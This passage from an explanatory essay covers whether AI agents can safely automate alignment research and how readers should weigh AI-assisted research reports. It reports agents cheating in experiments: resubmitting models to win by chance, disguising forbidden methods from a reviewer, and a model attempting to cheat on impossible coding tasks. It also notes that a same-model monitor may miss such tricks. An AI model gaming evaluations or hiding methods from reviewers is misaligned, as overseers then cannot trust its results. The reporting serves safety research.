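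The rest of the case is mainly argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite current failures, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but they say many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. They predict that errors will become harder to catch.

### Where experiments can settle the question

*Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason for optimism. It argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Researchers can rerun an experiment, so a false claim copied from a weak source should fail when they test it.

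Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how well AI agents can reduce alignment failures that benchmarks can measure. They chose ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Separate software scored each attempt, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

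For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers, averaging 2.5 years of experience, proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their results while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

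In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, a small-scale version of Agent N aligning Agent N+1. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that use benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgement, to determine whether a method works, and they say their results may not apply to research that is harder to supervise. Their results therefore don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper they cite. Models do much worse when they have to compare research proposals without seeing any results, as in *TASTE*.

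Benchmarks also solve only part of the original problem. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, built on a single 2023 paper. The benchmarks could show that this approach raised scores, but not whether it caused harm they didn't measure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The agents also cheated sometimes. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Some tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the confirmed cases became a reported method. The final check for cheating used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that this model tends not to recognise.

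### Practices for people who use these reports

Four practices would reduce the risk of overestimating the evidence. Some parts have experimental support, while others are only reasoned.

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Trace important claims to their origins and state the result | Partly tested, on invented claims |
| Separate the developer's own evidence | Only reasoned |
| Read or rerun what the decision depends on | Rerunning tested, choosing what to rerun only reasoned |
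| Don't count a second assistant with the same search results as confirmation | Tested, but not on alignment questions |

Tracing a claim helps only if the result reaches the final report. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it correctly marked 97 of 100 weak-origin cases. When they passed only its written summary to the next step, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a label reduced that to three. A map of which pages cited which helped much less, as the model that laundered most still accepted 22 of 30 weak claims after seeing one. The report on the company's training method should therefore state explicitly that two origins were found, one of them the developer. A model would probably follow a wrong verdict just as readily, so someone should check the verdict on any claim that matters.

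*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes that AI agents check whether documents share an origin instead of counting them. Such a check must distinguish copying from ordinary citation. The university group's paper cites the company's preprint because it repeats the preprint's experiment, and a tool that treated every citation as copying would discard the only independent evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that deep-research agents link every key claim to specific evidence, which would make claims easier to trace to their origins.

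The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) already marks developers' evidence with an asterisk in its reference list. A paper gets one if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half its authors work at such a company. Readers can then see who produced a source, but there is no evidence here on whether the asterisk changes how they weigh it. It also can't show when an unmarked source merely repeats a marked one. A news story about the company's preprint would have no asterisk, so the label works best when readers also trace claims to their original source.

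Few people have time to read everything an assistant cites, but tracing citations to their origins shortens the list. In the example, the official can skip the eight restatements after confirming that they add nothing, and spend the time on the preprint and the replication. If the decision is important enough, the official should ask an independent team to rerun the experiment with its own scoring script, because even landmark studies can fail to reproduce, as Amgen found. Bowkis and colleagues warn against letting an agent choose a few key papers, because the assessment then depends on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. The official could instead ask how the answer would change without each origin, and check the origins whose removal would change it most.

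A second assistant can still help find mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems models reported when reviewing the same work. Two sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37–46%. Different models may notice different errors, although the overlap could also be lower because some models report more problems than others. But if both assistants have read the same preprint and its restatements, their agreement adds little evidence that the method works. The official would learn more by giving the second assistant only the preprint and asking what could be wrong with the experiment, because people can then check each objection.
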